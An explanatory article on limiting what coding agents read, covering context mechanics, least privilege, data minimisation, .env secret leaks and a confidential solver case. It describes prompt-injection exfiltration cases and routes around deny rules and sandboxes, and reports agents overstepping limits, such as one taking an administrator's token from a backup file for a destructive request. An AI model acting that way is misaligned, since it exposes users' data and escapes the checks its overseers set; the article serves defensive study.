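# Limiting What Coding Agents Read in a Codebase

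## How coding agents read code, and what reading less means

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools to search a codebase, open and edit files, and run programs. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model cannot access a disk directly, so a program called the harness carries out its tool calls, applies permission rules and assembles the context, which is the text the model has in front of it at a given step. The harness usually runs on the programmer's machine and the model on a provider's servers, so whatever the agent reads also travels over a network, including any passwords or customer addresses in the files. Security engineers and privacy regulators have therefore begun to ask whether an agent should read only what its task needs. The people who pay for agents have begun to ask this too, because providers bill by the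 token, the word fragment in which models process text.

### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows Claude Code through a small repair, using illustrative token counts. In one line, the programmer asks it to fix a bug that locks users out with a 401 error (the web's code for a failed login check) when their login refreshes.

| Step | Text that enters the context | Tokens |
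|---|---|---|
| The session starts | System prompt, saved notes, environment details, names of tools and skills, two rules files | 7,850 |
| The programmer types | The request | 45 |
| The model opens four files | auth.ts, tokens.ts, middleware.ts, auth.test.ts | 6,900 |
| The harness adds matching rules | Conventions for the API folder and for tests | 670 |
| The model searches for "refreshToken" | Search results from across the codebase | 600 |
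| The model explains the bug and edits two files | Analysis, edits, formatter messages | 2,020 |
| The model runs the tests | Test output | 1,200 |
| The model reports back | Summary | 400 |

A rules file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions that the harness loads automatically. The model picked the four source files itself. It started with auth.ts, followed an import to tokens.ts, traced the login flow into middleware.ts, and then read the existing tests. The programmer's terminal shows one line for each of these reads, and only the model receives the contents.

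The text an agent reads leaves the machine only with the next request to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange for OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the server its instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far in one request. In Bolin's example, the server responds with a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command locally, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything again, including the README's contents. The cycle repeats until the model replies to the user instead of calling another tool.

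Each request includes everything before it, so a file that the agent reads early is sent many times. If every step adds *k* tokens, *n* steps send roughly *kn*²/2 tokens in total, and a file opened at step 5 of a 50-step session is sent 45 times. Caching spares the provider most of the repeated computation, but Codex still sends the text. The server could store the conversation instead, but Bolin explains that Codex avoids this largely to support customers who have opted out of data storage. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which shortens later requests but doesn't affect those already sent. The server address is a setting, so an organisation can also point Codex at a compatible model on its own hardware and keep the file text inside its own network.

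How long Anthropic keeps the copies depends on the account. Its *Data usage* page gives 30 days as the standard retention period and five years for consumer accounts that allow training on their data; some enterprise customers can arrange for no retention. Claude Code also saves a transcript of the session, including file contents, in plain text on the user's disk and keeps it for 30 days by default.

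### How much of the work is reading

In the walkthrough, file reads and search results make up 63% of the tokens that enter after startup. The share was higher in measured runs. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorted the actions of Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately simple research agent, as it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that each call for a patch. Read operations took 76.1% of the tokens, running programs 12.1% and editing 11.8%. Read operations include any command that inspects a file or directory, such as `cat`, `grep` and `head`, so they cover searching as well as opening files. The agent averaged 51 rounds per issue, so early reads had many rounds in which to accumulate. GLM-4.6 showed a similar pattern.

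The figure describes token use by one simple agent with a 2025 model. It doesn't show how much of the reading the agent could have skipped, because an agent that needed everything it opened could produce the same percentage as one that opened files unnecessarily. Anthropic's *Context window* lists a limit of a million tokens for its recent models, about fifty times what the whole bug fix used, so limited space alone is no longer enough to show that the agent should read less.

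### What an agent could read, does read and needs to read

The reachable set is everything the agent could read with the access it has. For Claude Code, this includes the project folder and, through the terminal, nearly everything the user can open. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." People use ignore files and deny rules, which name paths the agent should not open, to try to shrink this set. The read set is everything that entered the context during the task. In the bug fix, it consisted of four source files, some search results, the test output and the rules files.

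The needed set is the smallest set of material sufficient for the task, and nobody can identify it from the record of a session alone. The agent changed auth.ts and auth.test.ts, so this fix needed those files. Only a second run without middleware.ts would show whether the agent needed that file to find the fault. A different fix might have needed different files, so a task can have more than one needed set.

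Reading a file is also different from using it. An agent may open a file without using its contents, or may use a file it never reads, as when it runs a test suite that loads a database password and prints only a pass count. Both differ from disclosure, which happens when the text reaches someone who should not have it, for example through a public commit or a web request. With a hosted model, every read sends text to the provider, and whether that counts as disclosure depends on the contract and on whose data it is.

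These differences matter for the common practice of saving tokens by handing research to a subagent, a separate session with its own context. Later in Anthropic's walkthrough, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. This keeps the main context small, but the model provider still receives all 6,100 tokens.

### Least privilege and data minimisation

The idea of reading less draws on two older security principles. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. The other principle is to deny access by default, so that a designer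 has to justify anything a program is allowed to reach. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues observe that coding agents routinely reverse this default, because once installed they inherit the user's files, credentials and network access.

Data minimisation comes from privacy law. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The neighbouring clauses require those purposes to be specified and explicit, and limit how long the data may be kept in a form that identifies people. Because the data must be "adequate", processing too little for the purpose also breaches the rule.

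Least privilege limits which files of any kind an agent can read, while data minimisation limits the personal data it actually collects to what a stated purpose requires. An agent can satisfy either one and break the other. If it has access to the whole machine but opens only one harmless file, it has collected no personal data, but it has far more privilege than the job requires. An agent confined to the one folder it needs satisfies least privilege, but if it opens every customer record there to correct a spelling mistake on a button, it collects personal data that its purpose doesn't require.

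Regulators have started to apply both ideas to agents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in January 2026 in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It also likened managing an agent's access to personal information to least privilege. Guidance from Spain's regulator also covers changing the data, listing filtering and pseudonymisation alongside access policies, according to Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*.

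### Planted instructions and the lethal trifecta

Reading files can be dangerous even when they hold no secrets. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can be in a code comment, a bug report or the documentation of a downloaded package. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because the user's request and the file's contents end up in one sequence of tokens. Jailbreaking differs in that the user talks the model into breaking its own rules, whereas in an injection the user is the victim.

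The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the text it reads can use it to steal some of the data. A coding agent in ordinary use has all three, because it works on a private codebase, reads code and documentation by strangers, and can run commands that use the network. In May 2025, researchers demonstrated such an attack on an agent connected to GitHub. A malicious issue in a public repository led the agent to fetch data from private repositories and publish it in a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read.

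This kind of data theft requires an agent that can read private data, read untrusted text, and send data out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents it. Limiting what the agent reads restricts the first two. The alternative is to leave reading unrestricted and block the agent from sending data out.

### Narrow the reading or close the exits

Most products lean towards restricting how data can leave. Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter of a software company's guide to coding agents, explains that taking private data away is usually impossible because private code is what the agent is there to work on. Products therefore tend to allow reads broadly and to ask the user before writes, shell commands and network calls. In the bug fix, the programmer named no file, and the model learned that tokens.ts mattered by following an import from auth.ts. A programmer who had to list the permitted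 files beforehand would have needed to know part of the answer already. In June 2026 Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, called the outgoing channel "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. Saltzer and Schroeder had already named this goal "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program have the data while preventing it from releasing that data.

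Software Mansion concedes that blocking an agent's outward communication is "surprisingly impractical", since a link in a reply or a compromised tool can carry data out, and an agent barred from the download command `curl` can write a Python script to do the same. The connection to the model has to stay open for the agent to work at all. In January 2026 the security firm Prompt Armor exploited this connection in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, so the attack had the agent upload the user's files there under the attacker's account.

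Asking the user is also a weak safeguard. In a controlled study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for most such prompts, uses a classifier to review the agent's actions and block risky ones. It would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. In an outside test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against its models in auto mode.

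That is the best evidence so far for letting agents read widely. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant human approval but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version could catch a package whose setup instructions have the agent run a second, malicious package before the tests. Two months after recommending cutting off the outgoing channel, Willison decided to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

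Narrowing what an agent reads keeps text out of its context, so that text cannot leak from there by any route, including routes nobody has thought of. An injection in a file the agent never opens also has no effect. Controls on outgoing data don't address the copy that the provider receives, however well the harness guards the network, or the GDPR's necessity test, which applies even when nothing leaks. Narrowing helps with both. But it does not stop a misled agent from deleting the files it can reach, so limits on actions are still useful.

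How much narrowing an agent's access hurts its work depends on how well people can predict what information it will need. The organisations and experts that the ICO consulted disagreed about whether to limit access in advance. Many wanted people to choose upfront what an agent may see for a given purpose. Others preferred to give it more information from the start, because agents perform better with more context. Some suggested avoiding the need for prediction by starting with little access and expanding it once the system has proved that it works correctly.

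## Secrets in project files: the .env tests and the leaked permission settings

Passwords and access keys should be an easy case for limiting what an agent reads. A programmer may not know in advance which source files a repair will involve, but can be fairly sure that it won't require the actual database password. But developers usually keep passwords and keys in the folder where the agent works, and these secrets can enter its context by several routes. Most products' controls block only some of them.

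### What a .env file holds, and how the model gets to see it

A .env file is a short text file of settings that a program loads when it starts. A small online shop might have this one:

```
DATABASE_URL=postgres://shop:blue-heron-42@db.example.com/orders
PAYMENT_API_KEY=example-81f3
DEBUG=true
```

The first line combines a user name, a password and the database's address in one string. When the shop's program starts, it copies each line into its environment variables. These are named values that the operating system keeps for a running program and passes on to any other program that the running program starts. The source code refers to `DATABASE_URL` by name, so programmers can share the code without sharing the password, and each laptop and server can have its own values. The file is in the project folder because the program looks for it there. Developers add it to .gitignore, a list of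 files for the version-control program Git to leave out of the project's shared history, so that they don't publish it by accident.

This arrangement guards against publishing secrets through Git, but it doesn't stop other programs on the same machine, including coding agents, from reading them.

The simplest way for a secret to enter the context is for the agent to read the file that holds it. If the shop's tests fail because they can't reach the database, the agent might reasonably open .env, which sends all three lines to the model. A search can also expose the password, even if the agent never chooses to open .env. The command `grep -r DATABASE_URL .` prints every line that contains the name, including the one in .env with the password. A failing test may also print the full connection string in its error message. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and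 the Road to Secure Autonomy*, list error messages, failing tests and logs among the text that returns to the context.

The command `env` prints every environment variable that the agent's shell has inherited, whichever file the values came from. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents with a program that unintentionally left the API keys of four AI companies in every agent's environment. One agent listed its environment during a task that didn't require it, which printed all four keys. No run used another company's key, but the printed keys remained in the agent's context and in the transcript.

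People also give agents secrets directly. *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, gives the example of a developer who pastes a failing web request, including its key, into the chat to ask why it fails. The security firm Radware found live keys in rules files, which enter the context before the agent has decided to read anything. According to Radware's *The New .env*, one recurring text was a note on fixing an "API key invalid" error.

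Sonar also reports that a security researcher captured the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found it uploading developers' entire Git repositories to cloud storage. A decoy key and database password in a .env file appeared in the traffic unaltered. Limits on which files the model may open don't protect secrets if the program running the model uploads the whole folder.

### The Register's test

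In January 2026 reporters tried to hide a .env file from Claude Code version 2.1.12. The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) describes a folder containing a .env file with sample secrets and a .claudeignore file that listed `.env` and `.env.*`. The reporters asked Claude Code to read the .env file, and it did. Listing the file in .gitignore also didn't prevent this, although the setting "Respect .gitignore in file picker" was on by default. The model printed the secrets along with a reminder to keep the file out of version control.

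When asked how to stop it from reading a .env file, Claude had recommended .claudeignore and said that Claude Code would refuse to open anything listed there. Claude Code didn't enforce this, and a developer who took the advice would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

A deny rule did work when the reporters put it in settings.json, the harness's own configuration file, and Claude reported that the permission settings had blocked the read. The Register also found user complaints about these rules. An absolute path has to begin with two slashes instead of one, and one bug report described files loading into memory despite a deny rule.

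The reporters asked for the .env file directly, so their test shows that the agent could still read it, but not how often an agent opens such a file unprompted during ordinary work. Their evidence that the deny rule works is also limited, since they describe one refused read and no attempt to get the same text through a search or a shell command.

*Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026), a handbook checked against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November, sorts the controls in Claude Code (which had reached version 2.1.322 by that month) into four layers: written instructions, permission rules, sandboxing, and isolation by the operating system. Instructions are advisory, and the other three are enforced. The list doesn't include ignore files, which leaves permission rules and the sandbox as the places to name a .env file. Companies can also impose settings centrally, and Soldani describes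 this managed policy as the only control that a user can't undo.

### Hiding noise and withholding secrets

Other products do enforce ignore files. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a .cursorignore file, and GitHub Copilot lets organisations list paths in its content exclusion setting. How much any such list protects depends on which of the agent's tools apply it. Docker's *Ignoring files* is unusually clear about this for Docker's own agent, which treats two lists differently.

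By default, Docker's agent leaves files named in .gitignore out of directory listings and searches, but it can still open them by name. Docker considers this reasonable for build output, the files a compiler generates, which are "noise rather than secret". They waste tokens when they appear in every search, but opening one does no harm. A second list, .agentsignore, is for content the agent shouldn't have at all. The harness leaves these files out of listings and searches, and also blocks the agent from reading, writing or editing them.

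The distinction helps explain why `.gitignore` makes a poor privacy setting. Developers list the `build/` folder because it is clutter and `.env` because it is secret, but nothing in the file records the difference. A tool that treats every entry as clutter leaves the passwords readable, while one that treats every entry as secret prevents the agent from inspecting the compiler's output when a build goes wrong.

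.agentsignore applies only to Docker's file tools. An agent with shell access can still run `cat secrets.env`, because the file tools don't inspect shell commands. The language server, a helper program that looks up definitions in code, also reads the disk directly. Docker notes a smaller gap in the permission rules it derives from .agentsignore. These rules check only the path as the model typed it, so `./secrets.env` can get past a rule written for `secrets.env`. The file tools avoid this problem by working out a file's true location before they check the list. For a real boundary, Docker recommends restricting the shell or running the agent in a sandbox.

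Docker had guarded the file tools but not the shell. In June 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers found the reverse problem in the version of Claude Code that runs as an automated job on GitHub. It could strip secrets from the environment of the shell commands it started, but its Read tool lacked equivalent protection and could open `/proc/self/environ`, a special Linux file that lists the environment variables of the program reading it. Those variables included the job's Anthropic API key. Because the job also processes comments by strangers, a stranger could write a comment asking the agent to read that file.

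A sandbox avoids this mismatch because the operating system can block every program inside it from reading a file, however the request is made. But it would also block the shop's tests, which need the database password to run. A rule based on paths can't distinguish the test program from the agent that started it. The physics solver in the next section is a clearer example of this problem.

### Approved commands with passwords inside

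An agent that has read a password can also copy it somewhere less safe. Cornelißen (2026) describes a typical sequence in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*. A developer asks Claude Code to check something in the staging database, a test copy of the live one. The model proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration, such as `PGPASSWORD=blue-heron-42 psql -h db.example.com`. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and the harness saves the command verbatim as a permission rule in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`.

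The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for the results in the first three days of November 2026. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives its counts:

| Where Apiiro looked | What it found |
|---|---|
| 104,185 current copies of settings.local.json | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Earlier versions of that file in Git history | 734 more secrets in 509 repositories |
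| 76,011 copies of settings.json, the shared settings file | Secrets in 298 files |
| All of these, with saved agent conversations and other material | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, for a total of only 2,282. But 1,122 is the number of files, and those files held 1,379 secrets. Adding the 1,160 found elsewhere gives the published total of 2,539.

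Apiiro, which sells security products, counted a value as a real secret if it matched a known provider's key format (636 of the 1,379) or if it was a password or token stored alongside the address of a public server (743). It didn't test any of them, so the total may include credentials that don't work, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live. Database passwords were the largest group, with 379, and the files also held 43 logins for public servers. Half of the files had been in their repositories for at least 217 days.

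About one in ninety current copies of the permission settings file contained a secret. The risk grew as people approved more commands and the file got longer. Cornelißen reports Apiiro's finding that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent Claude models, which suggests that the harness causes it. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote the full approved command to a project file by default.

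The security firm Lakera had reported the same leak months earlier in npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits Kirill Efimov with first noticing the settings files inside published packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 packages and found 428 that included the settings file, and that 33 of those files contained live credentials. That is about one in 13 files, a much higher share than Apiiro's, though from a far smaller sample.

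To keep the file private, Claude Code adds the file's name to the user's personal Git ignore list when it first writes the file inside a repository. The list stays on that machine, so it has no effect on a colleague's copy. It also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.

Anthropic and Apiiro differ on how the files became public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that people had created and checked in the published copies by hand. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that 539 had a commit that changed the file and listed Claude as co-author. A user may have told the agent to commit everything, so we can't tell from this who decided to include the file. But in about half of the traced repositories, an agent helped commit the file and didn't keep the secret out.

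Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands, and said a basic secret scan and checks in auto mode were under consideration. In the meantime, Cherny suggested using auto mode instead of permission rules and turning on GitHub's secret scanning. Scanning would catch only some of these leaks. IT Post reports that Apiiro ran two widely used scanners over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Scanners recognise the fixed formats of commercial keys well, but a password after `PGPASSWORD=` or `sshpass -p` can be any word.

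Limiting what the model read would have prevented part of this. A model that had never read the database password could have written the command with the variable's name, as `psql "$DATABASE_URL"`, and the saved rule would have contained no secret. It wouldn't have helped where the user pasted the password into the chat. Once the harness has saved a password in settings.local.json, a rule that protects .env no longer covers every copy in the folder. Even after someone deletes the file, the secret survives in Git's history and in other people's copies, so Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever held.

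### Asking the agent not to look

A team can also use a rules file to tell the agent not to open .env and never to print a key. This takes a minute and works with any agent, but it depends on the model to comply, as do most of the defences that Jha and colleagues reviewed in their survey of 142 studies.

Dhuri tested such a file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model). The agents did a set of small programming tasks with a 278-word rules file, with no rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Three of the agents also faced situations in which a forbidden action would have been convenient. In one set of five repositories, the access token supplied for the job had expired or belonged to the wrong system, and a token with much broader rights was in a file the task didn't require.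 For these runs, the rules file had an extra line about the boundary being tested. Permission prompts were off. For the tests that involved a web service, Dhuri placed a gate in front of the service, a simple filter with no model in it that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Five runs are too few to show whether the rules file made a difference. Because of a mistake in the script, every run with the rules file or with no file went through the gate, so it is unknown how many of those attempts would have succeeded without the gate. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

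The result closest to the .env problem is more favourable to written rules. Without the rules file, OpenCode found an access token in the repository and used it on the service in all five runs. With the rules file, no such token reached the service in any of five runs. The instruction seems to have had some effect, though five runs are very few. In one of the runs with the rules file, OpenCode still took an administrator's token from a backup file and tried to use it for a destructive request, and only the gate stopped it.

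In the same experiment, agents interpreted one instruction differently. A line in the file required certain requests to carry an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. Codex CLI applied this to parts of the program that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. With the same file, the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. The line didn't concern secrets, but a ban on "sensitive files" is at least as open to interpretation. A deny rule for .env avoids this problem because it has the same meaning whichever model is running.

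Dhuri's rules file also required credentials to come only from environment variables, never from source code. This standard advice keeps passwords out of Git, but it also puts them all in one place, where an agent can print them with a single short command.

### Keeping the secret where the agent can't get it

On the forum of Auth0, a company that sells login software, *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* advises developers to "never grant AI agents access to secrets you must protect." But the work often requires a secret even when the model doesn't need to see it. The shop's tests have to log in to a database, and developers have several ways to make this possible without showing the model the password.

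Masking replaces a secret with a placeholder before the text reaches the model. It can happen in the harness or in a gateway, a server through which a company routes all its requests to model providers. Roleke, whose company sells such a gateway, argues that a firm with hundreds of small projects can't realistically enforce safe storage in all of them. A gateway covers every project at once. But a gateway that recognises secrets by their format will tend to miss the kind of free-form passwords that both scanners missed in Apiiro's files. Software can instead search for the exact values in a known .env file, which catches a password of any shape but only where someone has registered it. Masking also makes it harder to repair a faulty secret, because a model that receives only a placeholder can't find an error such as a stray space at the end of a key.

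Masking keeps a secret out of the context, the transcript and the provider's copy, but the secret is still on the disk and the agent can still use it. For example, the agent can write a script that loads .env and sends the contents to another server without the password ever entering the model's context.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a leak matters. If the harness or a login service issues a token that expires after an hour, a copy in a public repository is useless by the time most people could find it. The leaks Apiiro found had a median exposure of 217 days, so expiry after an hour would have made nearly all of them harmless. It doesn't help during that hour, and it works only if every credential within reach is short-lived. In Dhuri's repositories with the expired job tokens, the agent could reach a stronger token, and the expiry gave it a reason to look for one.

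A secrets manager, a program that stores credentials in encrypted form, can keep a password out of the project folder. The agent runs the test suite through the manager, which puts the password in the environment of that one process. The agent sees the command and its output. If the user permanently approves the command, the saved rule contains the manager's name but not the password. The password can still leak through the output. A test that prints its connection string puts the password back in the agent's context, and an agent that may choose any command can have the manager run `env`, which prints the environment variables. Most managers also have a command that displays a secret directly, and running it in an agent's session writes the password into the transcript.

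A broker goes further and uses the key on the agent's behalf. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request to the database or payment service. The key never enters a program that the agent controls, so no search, dump or error message on the agent's side can reveal it. A misled agent can still send a request to delete every order in the shop, so the broker also has to check what each request would do.

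Dhuri's gate performed that check and blocked all 11 forbidden requests it received. It could do so because Dhuri had built the service and knew in advance which requests to forbid. A team that puts a broker in front of a real database has to predict which requests the work will require, instead of which files the agent will read.

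## A physics solver the compiler may read and the agent may not

A secrets manager or a broker can keep a password out of the project folder. Source code is harder to withhold because the compiler, which translates it into a form the computer can run, has to read all of it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a project in which some of the source code was confidential.

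Shobhan Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a flow solver, a program that computes how fluids move. Such solvers usually combine an open-source base with a research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. Those models may be unpublished, and some have licences that let the group publish results but not share the algorithms. The agent edits the solver, builds it, reads the compiler's error messages and corrects its edits. The compiler must read the confidential files to build the solver, but if the agent reads them too, their contents go to the model provider.

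Roy therefore wanted a rule that the compiler may read these files and the agent may not. The task needs the files, but they don't need to enter the agent's context. Roy's one concession was that the agent could see ordinary error messages, even though these sometimes quote the line that the compiler rejected.

### What each control can name

The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account and inside the same container, an isolated environment with its own view of the disk. A request to open a protected file therefore looks the same from either program. The compiler opens the file to turn it into machine code on the same computer, while the agent opens it to read it into its context, and the text then leaves the machine.

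Roy's setup had four controls, and none of those that enforce anything can name the program that is reading. Roy checked them against fifteen routes by which a protected file could reach the agent:

| Control | What it can name | Routes it refuses, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A user account and the folders available inside | 0 |
| Permission rules | The text of a command, or a path | 3 |
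| Sandbox | A path | 9 |
| Instruction file | A purpose | 0 |

The container could hide a folder completely, but the build uses the project folder that contains the protected files. The instruction file can state Roy's rule in full, but the rule works only if the agent follows it.

Roy considered only what an ordinary user can do. Such a user can't change the harness or load new security rules into the kernel, the core of the operating system, though an administrator of the host machine could load those rules.

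### Fifteen routes to the same file

The permission rules and the sandbox both block two of the routes: printing the file with a standard command, and passing it through a program that re-encodes it as text. The sandbox alone blocks seven routes, in which the command names no program on the deny list, reaches the file under another name, or starts a listed program from a different location. The sandbox can still refuse these reads because the operating system checks which file the process opens. The permission rules alone block one route, the agent's built-in file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

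Neither control covers the remaining five:

- a build recipe that prints the file as one of its steps
- the compiler, in a mode that prints source code instead of compiling it
- the version-control program, which can print a stored copy of the file
- a separate tool server that reads the file for the agent
- a hook, which is a script that the harness runs automatically at set points

Cursor documents a similar gap in its ignore list, which can't block terminal commands.

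Roy considers the compiler route the most important because it uses the same permission as the build. If the sandbox blocks the protected path, the build fails. The user can exempt the build from the sandbox, but according to Anthropic's documentation, such an exemption matches the text of the command and lifts every file restriction. The exemption therefore applies whether the compiler compiles the file or prints it.

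Roy's setup lacks what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. Two controls with different scopes can achieve it together if every access passes through at least one of them, but here five kinds of access pass through neither.

Roy based this classification mostly on reasoning. He alone rated fifteen routes against each of four controls, for 60 ratings in total. Four ratings came directly from the rules in use and five from explicit statements in Anthropic's documentation. Roy inferred another 21 from those statements or from how the shell works. The other 30 follow from the fact that every protected file is inside the container and the instruction file enforces nothing. Roy saw the harness refuse two of the routes on decoy files and didn't run the other thirteen. A successful attempt on the real files would have disclosed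 them, and a failed one would have shown only that one version of one command didn't work.

At least one rating may be out of date. Roy listed redirecting a file into a shell command as a route that only the sandbox covered, but according to Anthropic's November documentation, a deny rule for reading the file also applies in that case. The permission rules still don't stop a script that opens the file itself, and they can't specify which program may read it.

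### A deny list that kept growing

Roy also followed one deny list through four revisions in five weeks, while the two locations it protected stayed the same. The revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 new command names, and the list grew from 14 rules to 586. The last revision still added 30 rules, all for commands already on the list, so the falling number of new names didn't show that the list was nearly complete. Fifteen commands had rules for the protected folder but not for a separately protected file, because the script that generated the rules kept two lists of commands. The rule language has no way to require equal protection for both locations. Adding command names also can't close a route through a program that the build needs.

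The rules also interrupted harmless work. Roy counted 64 refusals in seven weeks of session records. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one broke a rule, but the harness refused the whole line. A typical line would have deleted the old build folder, then configured and compiled the solver. The deletion broke a rule, so the compilation didn't run either.

Most of these refusals had little to do with the confidential models. Roy attributed 28 to rules that confined the agent to certain locations, 26 to rules against destructive commands, and only four to protected files, although the sorting method may have undercounted the last group. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files. The record shows how disruptive it is to match commands by their text, but it provides little evidence of how disruptive it is to keep these particular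 files from the agent. A project whose confidential files change every day could have a very different record.

### Rules about purposes and rules about programs

Security researchers call a rule like Roy's purpose-based access control. Byun, Bertino and Li developed it for customer databases in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2004). For example, a company might be allowed to use an address for shipping but not for marketing. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of prohibited purposes, *P*. The system grants a request with purpose *p* only if *p* ∈ *A* and *p* ∉ *P*. For the solver's confidential files, *A* would contain compiling and *P* would contain showing the text to the model.

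The hard part is finding out *p*, for which Byun and colleagues discuss three methods. The system can ask the person making the request, which requires trusting that person completely. An instruction file requires the same trust in the agent. The system can also assign a fixed purpose to each program, but this fails for programs that do several things. Exempting the build from the rules has this problem, because a build can either compile a file or print it. The third method is to infer the purpose from the context, for example when a shipping clerk looks up an address during office hours. Roy notes that Byun and Li, in a 2008 article, judged this difficult to do accurately.

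Byun and colleagues proposed checking a stated purpose against facts such as the user's role and location. Claude Code's permission rules have no such facts to check, because the agent writes the whole command line.

An operating system can't observe a purpose, but it can observe which program opens a file. In 1985, W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed an access system that uses this, called type enforcement. As Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995), in *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype*, explain, it assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type. A table lists what each domain may do with each type, and the system denies everything else. The solver would need a table like this:

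| Domain | Open solver code | Confidential models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read and write | No access |
| Compiler | Read | Read |

When the agent starts the compiler, the new process moves into the compiler's domain. The build works, but the agent's own attempts to read the models fail. A new or renamed program gets no access unless someone adds it to the table, whereas a deny list permits any program it omits.

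SELinux, a security system built into the Linux kernel, supports type enforcement, but only an administrator of the host machine can load the policy. Type enforcement tables are also hard to maintain. Badger and colleagues warned that they quickly become too complex and designed a language for writing them more simply. Even a correct table controls only who may open a file, not what the compiler prints after reading it.

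### The compiler as a confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that caused this kind of trouble at Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time in the 1970s. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it stored usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

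The compiler had permission to write to that file only because of where the file was stored. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with both its own authority and the user's, and could not specify which authority it was using for each file.

The solver's compiler is in a similar position. It is allowed to open confidential models. The agent isn't, but it can tell the compiler to print their text. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that identify a file and authorise its use. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't have directed output there. Capabilities would likewise stop the agent from giving the compiler a protected file as input. But the build has to include the confidential models, so the compiler would still need its own access to them. The agent is also allowed to read the compiler's output, which could contain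 some of the protected text.

### A build broker and what it costs

An ordinary user can separate the agent from the compiler with a broker that runs the build. The protected files are kept under a second user account, outside the part of the disk the agent can reach. When the agent finishes an edit, it sends the broker a request that specifies only a revision of its code. The broker builds that revision with a recipe the agent can't change and returns a filtered reply. The agent can no longer choose the compiler's output mode or add a step that prints a file.

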